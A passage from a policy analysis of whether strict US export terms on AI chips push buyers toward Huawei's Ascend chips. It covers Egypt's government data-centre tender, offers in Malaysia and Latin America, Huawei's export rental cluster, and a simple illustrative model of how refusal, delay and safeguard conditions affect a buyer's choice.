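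The chip shortage could also end if investment in AI slows or production catches up with demand. Nvidia would then want customers it can do without today, and some of them might already have trained their staff on Ascend chips.

Some buyers will deal with both the US and China whatever the terms. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states would always be hedging their bets. If so, a Gulf ministry might buy a few Huawei chips even if US terms were lenient.

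### Where has Huawei offered Ascend chips?

The known offers are few, and most of the details come from anonymous sources.

| Date | Place | What Huawei or the buyer proposed | US terms at the time | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend units | No licence by destination; end of the AI Diffusion Rule announced six days earlier | Announcement withdrawn the next day |
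| 2025 | Gulf states and Southeast Asia | A few thousand older chips | Licence in the Gulf; none by destination in most of Southeast Asia | No known sale |
| 2025 | South Korea | Promotion of the 950 at an event | No licence by destination in practice | No known sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible use of the 950 in Huawei's own cloud | No licence by destination in most of the region | No launch date given |
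| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | Licence since 2023 | No award announced |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C chips for the sovereign cloud, number unknown | No licence by destination until November | No supplier announced |
| November 2026 | Foreign cloud customers | Rental of Ascend 950 clusters | Varied by country | On sale; no large customer named |

Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company supplies a few foreign customers but did not name them. They might be renting chips or testing small systems. So Huawei may have made sales that outsiders don't know about, but it would have good reason to publicise a large one.

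### Egypt's tender

Egypt invited bids for government AI data centres, and Huawei's offer became public on 26 August 2026. Bloomberg reported on the offer after seeing the documents, and Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026) carries that report in Arabic. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training models, plus 600 chips in two clusters for running them. The 600 could be 950s or the older 910B. Huawei said it could build everything in 12 months.

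The data centres would support military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for voice recognition and surveillance technology. They offered systems to identify people and vehicles using a national population database, and a platform to show a whole city on one screen. Both have been on the US Entity List since 2019.

By Western standards the project was small. If all the chips were 950DTs, their 8-bit arithmetic speed would equal that of

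2,008 × 1,030 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 460 Blackwell chips

Bloomberg similarly estimated that the chips Huawei offered would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. That would be plenty for running published models, but most of Huawei's offer was for training, where outside customers have had more trouble with Ascend.

When the Trump administration learned of the offer, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to compete with it. This is the best evidence so far that an Ascend bid can get Washington's attention, but it is weaker evidence that a bid can win better terms. Nobody has published an American counter-offer. It is not clear whether one reached the Egyptian government, or whether American officials reminded Egypt of the legal warning about Ascend.

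Huawei may have found an opening in Egypt because few others were trying to sell there, rather than because US terms were strict. Egypt had needed American permission to import advanced AI chips since 2023, but Washington does not appear to have publicly refused an Egyptian application. American AI companies had shown little interest in the country, and the administration had concentrated on richer Gulf states.

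The US was also interested in Egypt before the bid became public. At a forum held by the US Embassy in Cairo, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Steven Haines had promoted joint projects in data centres and Arabic-language AI (*Egypt is a serious market with tremendous potential*, Business Today Egypt). He also promised to address policy barriers to investment.

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI but signed no concrete AI agreements. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met an American consortium of data centre developers and an Egyptian-led group called Heka Data to discuss a large AI hub, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026).

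On 9 September Hindi announced a different project, a 200-megawatt AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology. The Peninsula's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026) reports that Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava will build the first 20 megawatts over three years for $200 million.

*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) presents the announcement as an American success. The article appeared on Alhurra, a broadcaster that the US government set up. Cassava had been planning to enter Egypt for some time, although the order of events seems to support Lee's interpretation. Shaltout said in April that the company would announce concrete plans there in 2026. An earlier agreement with Nvidia had provided for 12,000 GPUs across Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years, according to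 Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*. Huawei's bid may have sped up the announcement, but it can't have caused Cassava's original plan to enter Egypt.

The budget also suggests that the project is less impressive than its headline:

$1 billion ÷ 200 MW = $5 million per megawatt

Huang estimates that a full AI data centre costs $50 million to $60 million per megawatt, most of it for equipment. Egypt's project could therefore pay for buildings and power but would need much more money to fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips.

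Egypt does not appear to have awarded the original tender. It could still buy Huawei's chips for the government while Cassava's customers use Nvidia's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that neither Cairo nor Beijing is looking for an exclusive relationship.

Egypt's choice may depend heavily on what the United States lets it do with the chips. A location check would matter little to a government that wants a data centre on its own territory, but a ban on using the chips for facial recognition or military work could defeat the purpose of the project. If Washington insisted on such a ban and Egypt then bought from Huawei, that would be the clearest known case of a condition pushing a buyer to China. Some supporters of the ban might accept that result, since they would not want American chips used for surveillance.

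Egypt would face foreign legal risk with either supplier, as theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, points out. Azzam adds that further American restrictions could interrupt Huawei's deliveries and software updates. Avoiding a US licence would therefore not guarantee a reliable supply.

### Latin America and renting from China

Huawei is studying whether to use its Ascend 950 chips in its cloud and AI services in Latin America. Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business there, confirmed this at a technology conference in Rio de Janeiro (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Chen gave no timeline and said deployment was still at an early stage in China itself.

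Brazil did not need a licence to import American AI chips in June 2026, when Chen spoke, so Huawei's interest in Brazil can't have been a response to the licence requirement that the United States imposed five months later. If a Brazilian company rents Ascend chips in 2027, the new requirement may be only part of the reason.

Huawei has also started to serve foreign customers from inside China. In mid-November 2026, it and several other Chinese companies opened a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster of 950DTs for them on China's southern coast, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). If half of that money went on chips at the price Reuters reported, the cluster would have about 2,000 of them, roughly as many as Huawei offered Egypt.

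This arrangement lets Huawei win foreign customers without shipping its scarcest chips abroad, and Huawei can give Chinese users any capacity that foreigners don't want. It would suit a start-up looking for a cheap service, but it wouldn't work for a government that wants to keep its data within its own borders.

### Did the offers follow strict terms?

Many of the countries Huawei approached, including South Korea and most of Latin America, did not need licences for US chips at the time, though others, such as Egypt and the Gulf states, did. Malaysia's first Ascend announcement came days after Washington said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, and its second possible purchase came two months before Washington imposed a new licence requirement.

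Greater supply fits the timing of Huawei's offers somewhat better. In 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the 910C. By August 2026 it was offering Egypt its newest line. But Ascend chips were still scarce in China then, so spare capacity does not fully explain the offer either. Al-Eqtisadiah quotes a person familiar with Huawei's strategy as saying that the company's approach to each country largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with it.

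A country's ties to China make it hard to tell whether strict US terms led Huawei to make an offer there. The US is more likely to require licences for exports to a country with close ties to China, and Huawei is more likely to seek business in the same country. Strict terms and Huawei offers could therefore often appear together even if the terms had no effect on the offers.

Dates can also mislead, because a launch that follows a new rule may have been planned before it. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began selling its Ascend 950 cloud service abroad on 30 November 2026. That was eleven days after the new American rule took effect, but Huawei had set the date by 18 September, according to TechNode, two months before the United States announced the rule.

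The same problem can hide a real effect. A Malaysian company could have started planning an Ascend project in early 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule threatened to limit its access to Nvidia chips, and announced it only after Washington dropped the rule. The project would then appear to follow looser terms even though strict ones had prompted it.

Bids are also poor evidence of what buyers want, because Huawei decides when to make them. A better test would compare similar buyers who faced different American terms and had similar offers from Huawei. In Vietnam, FPT chose Nvidia despite a licence requirement, which is a useful counterexample. With so few cases and no confirmed large sale, nobody can sensibly estimate how many buyers a given condition drives away.

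### Why Huawei's success in China proves little about foreign buyers

ServerNews reports that Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that market shares there are hard to measure. Supporters of looser controls could cite this as proof that customers switch when they can't get what they want from the United States.

It does show that Chinese companies will use Ascend when they have to. But Washington bars them from buying Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing discourages them from buying some of the weaker ones that Washington allows. A Chinese company may also expect political favours or easier access to public contracts if it chooses a domestic supplier. Its decision is therefore very weak evidence of what a Thai company would do, since the Thai company can buy either brand and gains no favour with Beijing by choosing Huawei.

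China's leading AI companies also have far more engineers than most importers do. DeepSeek can write its own software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, but an importer such as an Egyptian ministry would have to wait for someone else to write them.

Huawei's home market matters for the later steps of the argument because Chinese customers pay for new chips and report software faults, which improves the product offered to foreign buyers. That improvement will continue whether or not the US government asks a Malaysian data centre to install a location check.

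### Refusal, delay, uncertainty and safeguards

The "restrictions" that people often say push buyers toward China can cause several different problems. A refusal leaves the buyer with no American chips. A delay means the chips arrive later, when they are worth less. Uncertainty makes it hard for the buyer to borrow money or sign up customers. A safeguard condition lets the buyer have the chips but adds an obligation.

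The AI Diffusion Rule combined most of these. Its caps were a partial refusal, its approval process risked delays, and buyers in the exempt countries had to make promises about resale. Evidence that the caps alarmed importers therefore does not show that a reporting duty would have alarmed them.

The difference can be illustrated with the earlier example, in which American chips without conditions leave the buyer with a gain of 40. Suppose that the Chinese alternative is worth either 5 or 30, and that each month of waiting costs the buyer 3. After a six-month delay, the American chips are worth

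40 − (6 × 3) = 22

Now suppose there is no delay but an even chance that Washington refuses the licence. A refusal wastes 20 in preparation costs, and the buyer then takes the Chinese chips. With the better Chinese alternative, applying for American chips is worth

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 25

With the poor one, it is worth

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (5 − 20) = 12.5

Finally, suppose that a location check costs the buyer 2.

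| What the buyer faces | Value of seeking US chips | Choice if the Chinese alternative is worth 5 | Choice if it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40 | American | American |
| Certain refusal | 0 | Chinese | Chinese |
| Six-month delay | 22 | American | Chinese |
| Even chance of refusal | 12.5 or 25 | American | Chinese |
| Location check | 38 | American | American |

These invented figures illustrate why a buyer who is refused a product can end up accepting even a poor substitute, as happened with armed drones. Delay and uncertainty start to affect the buyer's choice once the substitute is fairly good. A safeguard that places little burden on the buyer affects the choice only if the two products are already very close.

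The record for AI chips broadly suggests that strict US terms do not push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. G42 waited almost two years for its own approval without going back to Huawei. Cassava complained of slow access but kept building on Nvidia. Neither company is a perfect test, since G42 had promised to give up Huawei and Cassava is an Nvidia partner.

Uncertainty may do more damage than these cases suggest because it can stop a project, as could happen in Malaysia, where loans have stalled. A cancelled data centre hurts Nvidia and the host country, but it doesn't give Huawei a customer.

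Some safeguards are much more expensive than a location check. Turning away Chinese tenants could cost an operator half its income, but switching to Huawei's Ascend chips would not bring those tenants back. An off-switch might be more likely than a tenant restriction to push a government towards Huawei.

A safeguard can also make American chips more attractive if it leads to faster decisions. In the example, a buyer that accepts a location check and waits one month is left with

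40 − 2 − 3 = 35

The buyer would choose the American chips even if the Chinese alternative were worth 30. With a six-month delay and no check, it would have chosen the Chinese chips. But this works only if Washington approves the sale sooner.
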